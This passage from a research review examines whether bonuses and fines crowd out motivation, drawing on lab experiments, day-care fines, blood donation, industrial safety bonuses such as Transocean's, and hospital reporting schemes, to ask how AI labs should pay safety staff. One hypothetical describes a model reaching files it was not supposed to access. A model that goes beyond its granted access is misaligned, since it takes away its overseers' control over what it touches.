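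These figures may also be too large because of publication bias, which arises when some results are more likely to be reported than others. Cala, Havranek and colleagues (2022) point out in *Financial Incentives and Performance* that none of the earlier psychology meta-analyses they reviewed corrected for it. Lehtivuori used only peer-reviewed articles. Psychologists who expected rewards to do harm may have left experiments that found no harm unpublished. Many of the experiments were also small, so the ones that reached significance would tend to exaggerate the effect.

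### Pay and interest in real jobs

Lehtivuori analysed workplaces separately, using 42 samples of employees surveyed about their pay and motivation, and found no significant overall association between rewards and intrinsic motivation. Employees with higher base salaries reported somewhat more intrinsic motivation (a correlation of 0.19), as did those who received more positive feedback. The correlation for performance-based pay was 0.05, which is not significant, and the results varied enormously between samples.

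Correlations like these can't show what causes what. A company may give raises to people who already love their work, or good employers may both pay well and offer interesting jobs. In a further analysis, performance pay had a weak negative correlation with motivation (−0.10) where employees felt that it controlled them more than it informed them about how they were doing. Self-determination theory predicts this, but causation could easily run the other way, since an employee who has come to dislike her job may start to see everything her employer does as control.

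The surveys also measure something different from the experiments. An experimenter stops the payments and then watches a person do one task, whereas an employee answers a questionnaire about the whole job, usually while the bonus scheme is still running and sometimes months before she receives any money. Lehtivuori thinks these differences help explain why the effects are stronger in the laboratory. The survey results therefore don't refute the experiments. An AI lab that pays a safety bonus every year may never create the situation in which Deci found his effect, unless it cancels the scheme.

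### Whether pay improves the work

A lab might not care if a bonus reduces a researcher's interest in the work, as long as the work stays just as good. *Intrinsic Motivation and Extrinsic Incentives Jointly Predict Performance* (Cerasoli, Nicklin and Ford, 2014) examined how intrinsic motivation relates to performance, pooling 183 samples with 212,468 people from schools, workplaces and physical activities. People with more intrinsic motivation performed better whether or not there was an incentive, with correlations between 0.21 and 0.45.

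When Cerasoli and colleagues considered interest and incentives together, interest better predicted the quality of people's work, while incentives better predicted the quantity. They argue that tasks judged on quality tend to be more complex and demand more personal investment, whereas steady, structured effort is usually enough to raise a count, such as the number of boxes assembled. Much safety research depends on quality, so if researchers lost interest, the harm to a lab could outweigh the benefit of more finished tests.

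That is still an inference from correlations. People may enjoy work because they are good at it, and Cerasoli and colleagues admit that the influence probably runs both ways. They also found that intrinsic motivation predicted performance less well when incentives depended directly on performance, which they describe as a sort of crowding out. But a weaker correlation is not a fall in motivation. If a bonus gets bored employees to work as hard as interested ones, interest will predict performance less well even if everybody is as interested as before.

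Meta-analyses also disagree about whether financial incentives raise performance. A widely cited one by Antoinette Weibel, Katja Rost and Margit Osterloh (2010) found that incentives hurt performance on interesting tasks. Kim and colleagues (2022), who also reviewed the psychology literature, found that incentives improved performance. Cala and colleagues (2022) reported an effect close to zero in experimental economics.

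Cala and colleagues collected 1,568 estimates from 44 studies in economics journals. The studies measured such different things as school grades, blood donations, scores in games and output at work. To put them on one scale, the authors converted each estimate into a partial correlation,

r = t / √(t² + df)

where t is the estimate divided by its standard error and df, the degrees of freedom, is a little less than the number of observations. A study with t = 2 and df = 100 gives a partial correlation of about 0.2. The average over all the estimates was 0.046, which is already small.

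Then they corrected for publication bias. A small, noisy study needs a large estimate to reach statistical significance, so if researchers tend to discard insignificant results, the noisy studies that remain will report larger effects than the precise ones. One can correct for this by plotting the estimates against their standard errors, fitting a line and reading off the effect at a standard error of zero. Most versions of this method, and several methods that don't assume a straight line, gave a corrected effect of about 0.02. One model implied that significant positive results were almost three times as likely to be published as insignificant ones.

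When Cala and colleagues also allowed for differences between the studies, the effect was negligible in every field setting they examined and 0.07 in laboratory experiments (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.14). This difference may explain much of the disagreement with Kim and colleagues, who took 83% of their estimates from laboratory experiments, compared with 23% for Cala and colleagues. Kim and colleagues also did not correct for publication bias. Both meta-analyses found that incentives have a positive effect in the laboratory.

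The bias in economics seems to favour incentives, as one would expect from researchers who think incentives work. Only 25 of the 44 studies mention the theory that payment can crowd out motivation. Psychologists often expect incentives to do harm, so if both fields discard results that contradict their expectations, incentives could look too effective in economics journals and too harmful in psychology journals.

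A partial correlation of 0.07 can still be worth paying for. With two groups of equal size, it corresponds to a *d* of about 0.14. If workers produce an average of 100 units a day, with a standard deviation of 50, a bonus with this effect would add seven units a day. At the overall corrected figure of 0.02, it would add two. Whether either gain is worth the money depends on what the bonus costs. Cala and colleagues also had little evidence about jobs, since only 147 of their estimates concern performance at work. Their figures come from a discussion paper, so they may still change.

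### Why a null result doesn't show crowding out

Even combined with the other findings, the performance studies can't show that incentives fail to improve performance because they crowd out people's own motives. In the earlier invented example, a payment of 3.75 weakened the engineer's own motive but left her effort unchanged, so a study of effort alone would have found no effect. It would have found the same thing if she had ignored the payment or had already been working as hard as she could. To tell these cases apart, somebody would have to stop the payment and see whether her effort fell below its old level.

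Some results fit crowding out poorly. If lost interest were the main reason that incentives disappoint, incentives should work well on dull tasks, where people have little interest to lose. But in Cala and colleagues' uncorrected data, the average effect was 0.025 for unappealing tasks and 0.069 for appealing ones. Larger rewards also did no better than smaller ones. These are raw comparisons, and Cala and colleagues say that people differ over which tasks are dull, so a task that a researcher calls boring may still interest some participants. They also suggest that the reward may distract people, or that inconsistent measures of performance may hide a real effect. Esteves-Sorenson and Broce surveyed this kind of experiment and found that small samples add to the noise.

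### From puzzles to safety research

*When Do Financial Incentives Reduce Intrinsic Motivation?* notes that nearly all the experiments on intrinsic motivation used simple tasks such as puzzles and drawing, and that many of the participants were children. Most of the rest were students. These tasks have little in common with spending months working out whether a model can help somebody make a weapon. A student doing a puzzle for an afternoon has no career to protect and no colleagues who depend on her, and nobody gets hurt if she loses interest. Deci, Koestner and Ryan found that tangible rewards tended to do more harm to children than to college students, but two age groups are not enough to establish that the harm would be smaller still for older, more experienced staff at AI labs.

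The experiments also compare paid students with unpaid ones, whereas every member of a lab's safety staff already receives a salary, usually a large one. A manager considering a bonus is deciding whether to add to that pay. If being paid at all reduces interest in the work, the damage may have happened when the employee joined. If the damage comes from tying money to a particular act, a salary should be fairly harmless, but a bonus could still do harm. The experiments support the second view, because paying students just for turning up did not reduce their interest. But those students knew they would be leaving in an hour, and a salaried employee may feel that her pay depends on pleasing a manager even if no formal scheme links the two.

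This literature also says little about duty. The study that comes closest is an experiment by Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello (2008), which Ryan and colleagues describe. Toddlers averaging 20 months old watched an adult drop things or fail to reach them, and tried to help nearly 90% of the time. Each time they helped, some then received a cube that operated a jingling toy, while others got praise or no response. When they could later help without any reward, the toddlers who had earned cubes helped less than either of the other groups.

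Because this study tested helping rather than puzzles, it suggests that a reward can weaken the wish to be useful as well as the wish to have fun. But a toddler who stops helping may just be waiting for another cube. Toddlers also have no idea of professional responsibility, whereas an engineer deciding whether to report a flaw usually knows who could be hurt if she keeps quiet.

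## Field experiments on duty, donation and professional work

Economists have run field experiments on financial incentives for things people do from duty or consideration for others, such as giving blood or collecting a child on time. Some of these experiments found crowding out, most famously at some Israeli day-care centres, but more often the incentives had the intended effect.

### The day-care fine

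In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa in the first half of 1998. The centres closed at four o'clock, and when a parent was late, a teacher had to stay behind with the child. For four weeks the researchers only counted late pick-ups. Then six of the centres, chosen at random, posted notice of a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for parents who came more than ten minutes late, while the other four changed nothing. After twelve weeks the six centres cancelled the fine without giving a reason, and the researchers kept counting for another four weeks.

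| Average late pick-ups per centre per week | Weeks 1–4 | Weeks 5–16 (fine in force) | Weeks 17–20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness doubled under the fine and didn't come down when the fine ended. But the fined centres had about 34 children each, so even in the last month parents were on time for roughly nine in ten pick-ups.

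The usual reading is that parents had felt obliged not to impose on a teacher's kindness, and lost that reluctance once the fine made her time something they could buy. But Gneezy and Rustichini also offer an explanation in which nobody's motives change. The contract didn't specify what happened if parents were late, so a parent might have feared that the manager would eventually expel the child. The fine revealed that the worst consequence was 10 shekels, less than the price of an hour's babysitting. Parents tested this over three or four weeks, found that nothing else happened, and still knew it when the fine ended.

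The information explanation accounts for the last four weeks more easily. If parents had merely started to see the teacher's time as something for sale, they should have become more considerate when it was free again. To explain why they didn't, Gneezy and Rustichini have to add a social norm, "once a commodity, always a commodity". They conclude that their data can't rule out either explanation.

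Another of their experiments supports the idea of a changed relationship. They paid four groups a flat 60 shekels to answer 50 questions from an IQ test, and promised three of the groups an extra 0.1, 1 or 3 shekels for each correct answer. The group promised 0.1 shekels did worse than all the others, including the group promised nothing extra. Fear of an unknown penalty can't explain that result, although some people may have found the tiny payment insulting.

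Gneezy and Rustichini repeated the day-care experiment, partly in response to suggestions from the economist Ariel Rubinstein, and this time recorded every family's lateness. *The Second Day-Care Center Study* (2005), a short note, reports that lateness again rose in the six fined centres but not in the four others, and rose further after the fine ended. The increase was largest among families who had often been late before. This does not fit well with theories in which payment does most damage to the most committed people, who here would be the parents who were hardly ever late. It seems more likely that parents who already found four o'clock inconvenient learned that being late cost little.

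Other researchers have since described the same situation, and a similar one about tax reporting, to people on an online survey platform. Respondents said that a fine would make them more punctual and that they would return to their old habits once it was removed. They gave little sign that the fine weakened their sense of obligation. This counts only slightly against the Haifa result, because the situation was hypothetical and people may be bad at predicting how a fine would affect them.

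The experiment applies most directly to penalties. If a lab took a fixed sum off a team's bonus for skipping a safety review, a team in a hurry might decide the launch was worth the money. But the parents were customers inconveniencing somebody else's staff, so the experiment is much weaker evidence about the effect of paying employees to take care.

### Saying no to money and taking it

Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee's 1993 Swiss survey on nuclear waste seems closer to moral motivation. They asked 305 residents of an area under consideration for a waste repository whether they would accept one in their community, and 50.8% said they would. They then repeated the question, adding that parliament would compensate every resident with between about $2,200 and $6,500 a year, and support fell to 24.6%. When the interviewers raised the offer for those who refused, only one person changed their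 mind.

This pattern fits categorical crowding out, because willingness fell when money was offered and did not recover when the offer increased. But nobody in the survey had to live with a repository or turn down real money. Some residents who had just said they were willing to do a civic duty may not have wanted the interviewer to think they could be bought. Others may have refused in the hope of a higher offer.

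Researchers have studied both what people say about blood donation and what they do. In *Blood Donations and Incentives*, Goette and Stutzer offered rewards to more than 10,000 previous donors over three months. A lottery ticket significantly increased donations, particularly among less motivated donors, while a free cholesterol test made no clear difference. In *Will There Be Blood?*, Lacetera, Macis and Slonim (2012) combined records of nearly 14,000 American Red Cross blood drives with an experiment. Donations rose with the value of the reward, and the proportion of ineligible donors didn't increase, contrary to Titmuss's fear that payment would attract people whose blood was unsafe. In *The Effects of Information, Social and Economic Incentives*, which reports a large trial in Argentina, Iajya, Lacetera and colleagues found that the more valuable economic rewards brought in more blood,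 while smaller ones, information and social incentives did not.

In *When field studies diverge from lab experiments*, Macis counts 19 rewards that researchers had studied with real donors in four countries. Eighteen of them increased donations. The exception was a free cholesterol test, which had been among the most popular rewards when earlier researchers asked people what would persuade them to donate.

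Lacetera and Macis (2012), in *Time for Blood*, studied a law giving donors paid leave from work and found that donors went on donating more often even after they lost their eligibility for the leave. Perhaps donating had become a habit. This is the opposite of what happened to the invented engineer, whose motive fell from 10 to 7 and stayed there.

IZA World of Labor's *Incentives for prosocial activities*, a review from about 2016, argues that the studies that find harm mostly record what people say, while those that find benefits record what people do. People who know a researcher is listening have a reason to say that money wouldn't sway them. This argument explains the blood results well and gives a good reason to discount the nuclear survey. It doesn't explain Haifa well, because actual parents there behaved worse under a fine, whereas survey respondents expected to behave better. Surveys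 can mislead in either direction, so the safer conclusion is that they are poor evidence about the effects of payments.

The two sets of studies also differ in their rewards. Most of the rewards that worked with donors were things like T-shirts and gift cards, and organisers typically gave them to anyone who turned up, including people who then didn't donate. Donors could take these as thanks. Titmuss was worried about cash for blood, which these studies mostly didn't test. An early experiment by Upton (1973), which Macis describes, came closer. Offers of compensation made people who had never donated more likely to donate and previous donors less likely. Macis distrusts the result because Upton mentioned the money while recruiting subjects, which could have affected who took part. The objection is fair, but it leaves open whether cash puts off experienced donors.

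A Swedish experiment did use cash, though to encourage vaccination. In 2021 Pol Campos-Mercade and colleagues offered people 200 kronor, about $24, to get a first dose of a Covid-19 vaccine within 30 days. The payment raised the vaccination rate from 71.6% to about 75.8%. Several of the same researchers later looked for unintended harm. They found that people who had received the offer were no less likely to come back for later doses without payment, and they saw no sign that the offer had damaged people's sense of civic duty or their trust in the vaccine.

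The Swedish result is good evidence that a modest cash payment need not discourage a public-spirited act. However, vaccination also protects the person vaccinated and takes very little time. The payment was also expensive, at about 3,600 kronor per additional vaccination, because most of the money went to people who would have had the vaccine anyway. A lab that pays a bonus to safety staff who are already conscientious would face the same problem, even if the bonus didn't affect their motives.

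### Where the extra effort comes from

In the American study, Lacetera and colleagues found that a substantial part of the increase in donations came from donors who left neighbouring drives without rewards to attend drives that offered them, and that more valuable rewards drew more people away. According to IZA World of Labor, donors also moved their donations to periods when rewards were available. If a drive with gift cards collects 20 more donations than usual, but 8 of those donors would otherwise have gone to another drive nearby, the blood supply gains 12 donations.

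Charitable giving seems to work similarly. The review cites a survey by Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate to effective charities. Contributors said that about half of what they gave to one cause would otherwise have gone to other causes.

These donors still want to do good, but they do it where they are rewarded, much as the worker in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model moves her hours to the task that earns a bonus. Based on the evidence from blood drives, a lab that introduces a safety bonus should worry about staff shifting their effort to whatever earns the bonus before it worries about crowding out.

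Organisers of such schemes can reduce the shift by also rewarding neighbouring activities, but only if they can observe those activities. The Red Cross records attendance at every drive, whereas a lab has no comparable record of who asked an awkward question in a meeting.

### Payments to villagers

Governments and charities in many countries pay farmers and other land users to protect forests, rivers or wildlife, and critics worry that the land users will stop caring once the payments end. Vorlaufer, Steimanis and Plassenberg (2025), in *Payment for ecosystem services and crowding of conservation behavior*, pooled experiments in which 2,894 people who live off such resources made 44,540 decisions in conservation games. On average, payments increased conservation while they lasted, and participants did not conserve less after the payments stopped. This held whether the benefits went to the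 participants' own community or to outsiders.

These experiments were short games. Vorlaufer and colleagues themselves question how well they were designed and how far they apply to real conservation schemes. An average effect of zero could also hide losses among the people who cared most.

Lancker, Iyer and colleagues (2025), in *Do private incentives crowd out public good donations?*, tested for this kind of loss in rural Senegal. Each of 2,058 participants played two donation games with real money. In one, a participant divided 1,200 CFA francs (about $2, or half a day's farm wage) between herself and a village school, clinic or mosque. In the other, she received 1,000 francs, plus a 200-franc bonus if she gave away at least 200. Anyone who gave between 200 and 1,000 francs therefore had 1,200 to divide in both games, so the bonus gave her no financial reason to change her donation. If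 she gave less when there was a bonus, the bonus had presumably affected how she felt about giving.

Among the 1,792 people in this range, the average donation fell 13%, from 441 francs without the bonus to 386 with it. That figure is probably too high, because people tended to give less in whichever game they played second, and 69% played the game without the bonus first. The interviewers were supposed to toss a coin to decide the order, but Lancker and colleagues suspect that some skipped the toss. If half the participants had played each game first, the average donation would have fallen by about 36 francs, or 8%.

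The result also depended on the order. The fall was large when people had given freely before the bonus arrived, and there was no fall when the bonus came first. Lancker and colleagues think giving freely sets a reference point, so a payment introduced later feels like a change for the worse. People may also just have become less generous as the session went on. With two games per person, the experiment can't completely separate these explanations.

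People who gave the most without a bonus cut their donations most when there was one. For each additional 100 francs someone gave without the bonus, the bonus reduced her donation by about 47 francs more. Much of this pattern could arise because someone who gives unusually much in one game will tend to give a more ordinary amount in the other, with or without a bonus. It is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears that payment does most damage to the most committed. Lancker and colleagues say the result survives a check for this problem and that the differences between the two orders can't come from this drift toward the average, but the size of the 47-franc estimate is still somewhat doubtful.

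A lab manager might well choose a similar design, such as a bonus for every engineer who runs two extra safety tests a quarter. Engineers who had been running six without a bonus would have no financial reason to cut back, but if they reacted like the Senegalese participants, they might run five.

### Enjoyment, attendance and pay at work

Constança Esteves-Sorenson and Robert Broce reviewed 82 papers on whether pay undermines performance on enjoyable tasks and found a median of 15 subjects per condition. The typical experiment was therefore little larger than Deci's in 1971 and had the same weakness. Their own field test on enjoyable work did not support crowding out.

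Teaching is closer to safety work, since many people do this salaried job partly for moral reasons. IZA World of Labor describes an experiment at informal schools in rural India that introduced monitoring and extra pay for attendance. Teachers were absent much less during the trial and afterwards, which shows that an incentive can get paid professionals to do a neglected duty. However, the monitoring and pay were introduced together, so the experiment can't separate their effects, and attendance is far easier to check than teaching quality.

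The workplace study with the setting closest to AI research is less convincing. In *Perceived financial incentive salience and its undermining effect*, Saini, Uppal and Howard (2025) examined whether it matters how much people think about pay while they work, apart from how large it is or what it depends on. They surveyed 169 business students in India at the start and end of work placements that lasted eight to ten weeks, with fixed pay of about $1,200 to $8,400. They also surveyed 341 managers at an Indian research and development company twice, five to six weeks apart. The managers received a salary plus incentives tied to individual and company performance.

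The managers who were more conscious of the money reported less interest in their work a few weeks later. The association was modest (a standardised coefficient of −0.22) and stronger for those doing complex, unfamiliar work. The students showed no overall association. Those doing complex work were less interested in it if they were more conscious of the money, while those doing simple work were more interested. How much the students earned had almost no relation to how conscious they were of the money.

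Nobody assigned people at random to think about money, so these results can't establish that talking about a bonus does more harm than paying it, which would be useful for a lab to know. Being bored with the job could instead lead managers to think more about their pay. Self-determination theory also did poorly among the students. It predicts that those who felt more controlled would report less interest at the end, but they reported slightly more.

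A stranger problem is that, in both samples, people's interest in their work at the first survey was almost uncorrelated with their interest at the second (−0.02 and −0.03). People who like their work one month usually still like it the next. Saini and colleagues treat their results as evidence about changes in motivation, but adjusting for the first measurement accomplishes nothing if it doesn't predict the second. The study is at best a reason to run an experiment in which a company varies how often it mentions a bonus.

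### Who answers the advertisement

Pay may also change who applies. Two experiments with community health workers in Africa had opposite results on whether better prospects attract worse applicants.

Nava Ashraf, Oriana Bandiera and colleagues worked with the Zambian government as it recruited for a new health post. The recruitment posters emphasised career prospects in some districts and helping the community in others. Everyone who got the job had the same pay and the same chances of promotion, so any difference in performance came from who applied and was hired, rather than from how the incentives affected people on the job.

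The career posters attracted applicants who were less public-spirited on average, but this was because of the weaker candidates, whom the health service mostly didn't hire. The stronger candidates they attracted were as public-spirited as the others, and more talented. Health workers recruited through career posters made 29% more home visits, and child malnutrition in the areas they served fell by about a quarter.

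In Uganda, Erika Deserranno varied what applicants for a new health-promoter job expected to earn. Higher expected earnings attracted more applicants and made vacancies easier to fill. They also led people to think the job did less good for the community, which discouraged those who most wanted to help. Those people tended to stay longer and perform better once hired. Applicants seem to have drawn an inference from pay, as Bénabou and Tirole describe, though about the job's purpose rather than its unpleasantness.

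The Zambian experiment advertised a career, whereas the Ugandan one advertised earnings. The Zambian health service had enough good candidates to leave out the less committed ones. In Uganda, higher pay discouraged some of the people the employer most wanted from applying, so they couldn't be selected. The Ugandan job was also new, so applicants had little except the pay to judge it by. People applying for safety jobs at well-known AI labs can read about the work and talk to those who do it, so they should learn less from the pay. Some may still take a large share grant as a sign that the lab wants loyalty.

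### How close these people are to safety staff

The Zambian health workers are the most similar to AI lab staff. They held salaried jobs with a moral purpose, did them for months, and affected other people's health. The people the service hired were both ambitious and public-spirited, which is encouraging for labs that recruit with generous pay and prospects. The Indian teachers are also fairly similar. Blood donors and vaccine recipients are less similar because they perform a brief act that somebody else has defined, and the Haifa parents are the least similar.

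Many of the Senegalese participants were already giving more than the scheme required when the payments began. This may also be the usual situation in an AI safety team, though the participants otherwise have little in common with AI researchers. The field evidence for crowding out is most worrying in this situation, but it comes from a two-dollar game with a faulty coin toss.

All of these payments rewarded something the paying organisation wanted, such as blood donations or more home visits by health ministry staff. An evaluator who reports that a model is unsafe the week before its launch may be doing her job but telling her managers what they least want to hear. Her willingness to report depends on her sense of duty and on what she expects to happen to her afterwards, and none of these experiments varied that expectation.

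## Safety bonuses: records from hazardous industries and the little known from AI labs

Some safety bonuses pay employees for reporting problems, while others cost them money if they do. The effect depends on whether the employer rewards an outcome, such as a year with no recorded injuries, or an act, such as pointing out a hazard or taking part in a drill.

Both kinds are common in industry. In 2010, about 22% of American manufacturers rewarded low injury rates and 14% rewarded safe behaviour, according to *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), a review by the US Congress's audit office, the GAO. Some did both. One company bought its workers lunch if nobody had an injury that kept them off work, and gave a separate reward for the month's best safety suggestion.

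### What an honest report can cost

Suppose a lab promises each of the 20 people on a team $5,000 if the team goes a year without a reported safety incident. In March, an engineer notices that a model has reached files it wasn't supposed to have access to. If she reports this, the team loses $100,000. She may be willing to give up her own $5,000 for the sake of her conscience, but the other $95,000 belongs to the 19 people she works with every day. The lab could pay her $5,000 for the report, but her colleagues would still lose their money, and they would know that she had kept hers.

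The first report of the year eliminates the whole bonus, so later reports that year carry no further penalty. If the first report comes in March, the team has no financial reason to be careful until January. The lab could instead cut each person's bonus by $500 per incident. This would spread the penalty over several reports, but each one would still cost the team $10,000 until the bonus money ran out.

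Several experts GAO interviewed expected workers to behave much as this example suggests. They thought people were most likely to hide an injury when it was minor or easy to conceal and the reward was large. They also thought team rewards added pressure from colleagues. Many incidents at an AI lab would be easy to conceal because they cause no visible injury and only a few people may have looked at the logs.

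Little research supports the experts. GAO found 26 relevant studies published between 2001 and 2011. Six evaluated incentive programmes, and only two considered whether the programmes affected injury reporting. Both found no effect, but one, by Lauver and Lester, examined rewards for safe behaviour, so only the other tested bonuses for low injury rates. It relied on the impressions of nurses in two states about how often people at their workplaces reported injuries, and those impressions may have been wrong. Researchers usually can't get the medical records they would need to identify workers who were hurt but didn't report it.

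GAO also reviewed a more informative study, by Morantz and Mas, of a large retail chain that tested employees for drugs after accidents. The researchers found evidence that the testing discouraged employees from reporting minor injuries that were easy to hide. Employees who reported an injury faced a drug test rather than a lost bonus, but the result suggests that employees do keep quiet when a report is likely to cause them trouble.

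The best-known disaster at a company with this kind of bonus is the March 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, which killed 15 workers and injured 180 other people. The refinery tied workers' bonuses to low injury rates, and an independent panel later found that workers feared reprisals for reporting risky conditions. The two problems may have made each other worse, but fear of reprisals gives workers a reason to keep quiet even without a bonus, so the case can't show how much the bonus mattered.

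### What the US regulator allows

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) uses companies' injury records to decide where to send inspectors. A bonus that discourages reporting can therefore mislead the regulator as well as the employer. According to Occupational Health & Safety's *Incentive Federation Welcomes New OSHA Clarification* (2018), OSHA banned employers in 2016 from retaliating against people who report work-related injuries or illnesses, and it took a negative view of safety incentives under its head at the time, David Michaels.

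The agency later softened its position. Stille (2018), in *Clarification of OSHA's Position on Workplace Safety Incentive Programs*, told regional officials that employers may always reward people for reporting hazards or near misses. Employers may also pay bonuses for low injury rates, and withhold a bonus because of a reported injury, if they take adequate precautions to ensure that employees feel free to report.

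Stille warned that a promise not to retaliate may be inadequate when a report would cost someone a substantial reward. The memo suggests adding a reward for spotting unsafe conditions, training everyone in their right to report, and finding an accurate way to measure whether they are willing to. These precautions are sensible, but they are a legal standard, not evidence that they work. Even if a lab adopted all three, the engineer's report would still cost her team $100,000. The rule also covers only injuries and illnesses, so it would not protect her if she reported a misbehaving model that had hurt nobody.

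OSHA has been more favorable to small rewards for taking part in safety work, which workers don't lose by reporting an accident. Insurance Journal's *Do Safety Incentives Discourage Reporting of Job Injuries?* (2012) lists OSHA's examples: T-shirts for safety committee members, modest rewards for suggestions, and a party when everyone has finished safety training.

### Safer work and quieter work

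The number of recorded incidents is the number that happen multiplied by the share that staff report. If a company has 100 incidents a year and staff report 60% of them, it records 60. Suppose it introduces a bonus for keeping recorded incidents low, and the count falls to 42. There may now be only 70 incidents, with staff still reporting 60% of them. There may still be 100, with staff reporting 42%. The company may even have become more dangerous, with 140 incidents and staff reporting 30%. The records are the same in all three cases, so the company can't tell from them whether the bonus worked.

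One way around this is to look separately at incidents that are hard to hide. *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work*, a systematic review, describes a study of farms whose insurance premiums gave them a financial reason to avoid injury claims. Claims fell overall, but claims for injuries that kept someone off work for 30 days or more did not. Minor injuries are easier to leave unreported, so the pattern suggests that some people had stopped reporting them. The farms may instead have prevented minor accidents but not serious ones. Serious injuries are also rarer, which makes a real fall in them harder to detect.

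A rise in reports is also ambiguous. *Can Survey Measures Predict Key Performance Indicators of Safety?*, a study of the shipping industry, notes that a ship with many reported near misses may be dangerous or may have an alert crew. Three of the four studies of safety culture and reporting that GAO reviewed found that a better culture made people more likely to report. If a lab improves its culture, its count of reported incidents may well go up, and a bonus for low counts would then penalize staff for the improvement.

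Customers can add to the pressure for low numbers. GAO found that 38% of contract manufacturers whose prospective customers asked for their injury rates had bonuses for low rates, compared with 13% of those that weren't asked. These companies may have wanted safer factories, better-looking figures or both. An AI lab that had to show customers its incident count would also be tempted to make the count look better.

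### Transocean's best year

On 20 April 2010 the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 people, nine of whom worked for the rig's owner, Transocean. The following spring the company told shareholders that, by its statistical measures, 2010 had been "the best year in safety performance" in its history. *Bonuses come first at Transocean* (Barr, 2011) called this the corporate public relations blunder of the year.

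The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates what companies tell investors, asked Transocean for a better explanation of how it had calculated its executives' bonuses. Transocean (2011) replied that safety accounted for a quarter of the target bonus, divided equally between two measures.

| Safety measure, 2010 | Target | Result | Payout by formula, % of target | Payout after the board committee's decision |
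|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recordable incidents per 200,000 hours worked | 0.73 | 0.74 | 95.2% | 0% |
| Potential severity of incidents | 38.0 | 35.4 | 134.8% | 134.8% |
| Both together | | | 115% | 67.4% |

The incident rate counts a death the same as any injury that needs more than minor first aid. The severity measure was meant to reflect how bad an incident could have been. The managers responsible for a rig scored each incident from 1, if it could have required minor first aid, to 30, if it could have killed someone, and the company reviewed the scores. Because each incident got one score and the scale stopped at 30, an explosion that killed 11 people apparently counted no more than a dropped pipe that could have killed one.

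The formula would have given the executives more than their full safety bonus in the year of the disaster. The chief executive, Steven Newman, recommended paying nothing for the incident rate, and the board's compensation committee agreed but still paid for the severity score. Newman's salary and target bonus were each $900,000, and the safety part of his bonus came to roughly $150,000. The parts for cash flow and new rigs paid nothing that year, so safety provided more than a third of the executives' bonuses. After widespread press coverage, they said they would donate their safety bonuses to the families of the dead (Dittrick, *Transocean executives to donate safety bonuses*).

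Under-reporting can't explain any of this, because everybody knew about the deaths. The measures mostly tracked ordinary accidents, and a crew can be very good at avoiding those even when its well is close to blowing out. An AI lab would make the same mistake if it counted a chatbot's rude answer and a model's help with a biological weapon as one incident each.

The committee had been tougher in earlier years. It paid nothing for safety in 2008, largely because workers had died, and it cancelled the executives' whole bonus for 2009 after deaths in four regions, although Transocean reported its best incident rate up to then that year. The Deepwater Horizon exploded a few months later, when the executives had just lost an entire bonus over safety and had about as strong a financial reason to prevent deaths as this scheme could give them. One disaster doesn't prove that the penalty was useless.

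Microsoft chose a different kind of measure in 2024, when it said it would base part of its senior leaders' pay on progress towards its security plans and milestones. Meeting a milestone is closer to an action than an outcome, and an executive doesn't lose credit for it by admitting to a breach. But leaders could complete every item in the plan and still miss a flaw that nobody had thought to include, as Holmstrom and Milgrom's model of unmeasured work would predict.

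### Paying hospital staff to report

Hospitals have tried paying staff directly for safety reports, often residents, doctors still in specialist training. Residents see many mistakes but seldom report them. At Duke University's hospitals, trainees filed 74 of the 16,498 safety reports in the year before an incentive programme began. Turner, Bae and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Resident and Fellow Engagement in Patient Safety*, found that trainees filed 1,288 reports in the programme's first year, 1,234 in its second and 1,350 in its third.

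Duke set each training programme a collective target, an average of two reports per trainee, and 516 trainees received the payment. This reversed the incentive in the 20-person bonus, because a trainee who reported a mistake brought her colleagues closer to being paid and gave them a reason to welcome the report. The drawback is that trainees who reported nothing could apparently be paid too.

It is hard to tell how much of the increase was due to the payment because, as Rumack notes in *Incentives Can Drive Change in Residents' Patient Care*, Duke also introduced a training module, feedback and scorecards comparing the programmes. The same problem affects *A novel approach to increase residents' involvement in reporting adverse events*, in which Scott, Weimer and English (2011) offered residents a retirement benefit worth 1.5% of salary alongside an educational campaign. Reporting rose 5.6-fold.

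Differences within Duke suggest that something besides money mattered a lot. *Success of a Resident-Led Safety Council*, by Cohen, Pelletier and colleagues, reports that paediatric residents filed an average of 3.8 reports each in 2016–17, while other trainees filed 1.1. Duke's payment was for trainees in general, so it doesn't readily explain this gap. The paediatric residents ran an unfunded safety council that reviewed reports and fixed problems such as inconsistent equipment in patients' rooms. The council may not explain the gap either, because paediatric residents were already filing 3.0 reports each two years earlier and the rise since then was not statistically significant. Another possible factor is that many senior paediatricians worked with the hospital's safety centre.

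In *Show Me the Money, I'll Show You My Complications*, Cook-Richardson, Addo and colleagues (2022) examined what happened when a Maryland hospital paid surgeons for reporting their own incidents. Total reports rose from 35 to 183. The percentages they give imply that almost all of the increase came from physicians, whose reports rose from 13 to 124, and physician assistants, whose reports rose from 1 to 34, while everyone else's rose only from 21 to 25. If surgery had simply become more dangerous, nurses and other staff would probably have reported more as well. So it looks as if surgeons and their assistants became more willing to disclose complications, which are uncomfortable for a surgeon to admit.

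*Increasing Patient Safety Event Reporting Among Pediatric Residents* (Vijayan and Limon, 2022) describes a project at a California children's hospital that introduced three unpaid measures first and a financial incentive last.

| Stage | Average reports per month |
|---|---|
| Before the project | 0.6 |
| Lectures on safety reporting | 5.8 |
| Hospital leaders track residents' reports | 8.8 |
| Residents hear what happened to their reports | 12.3 |
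| $10 prize for the best proposed solution | 16.6 |

Vijayan and Limon credit feedback with the biggest improvement and say that the money brought no further increase. Their averages don't really support either claim. Reports rose most after the lectures, and they rose slightly more after the prize was introduced than after feedback was. But the differences between stages were not statistically significant, and the stages overlapped, so the later gains could be delayed effects of the earlier measures. A $10 prize for one person is also a very small financial incentive. The project does show that a hospital can go from almost no reports to about 12 a month without paying anyone. *A Quality Improvement Initiative to Improve Patient Safety Event Reporting by Residents* describes a similar rise from a programme without payments, and the rise mostly lasted over the following nine months.

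### Useful reports, and what happens when payment stops

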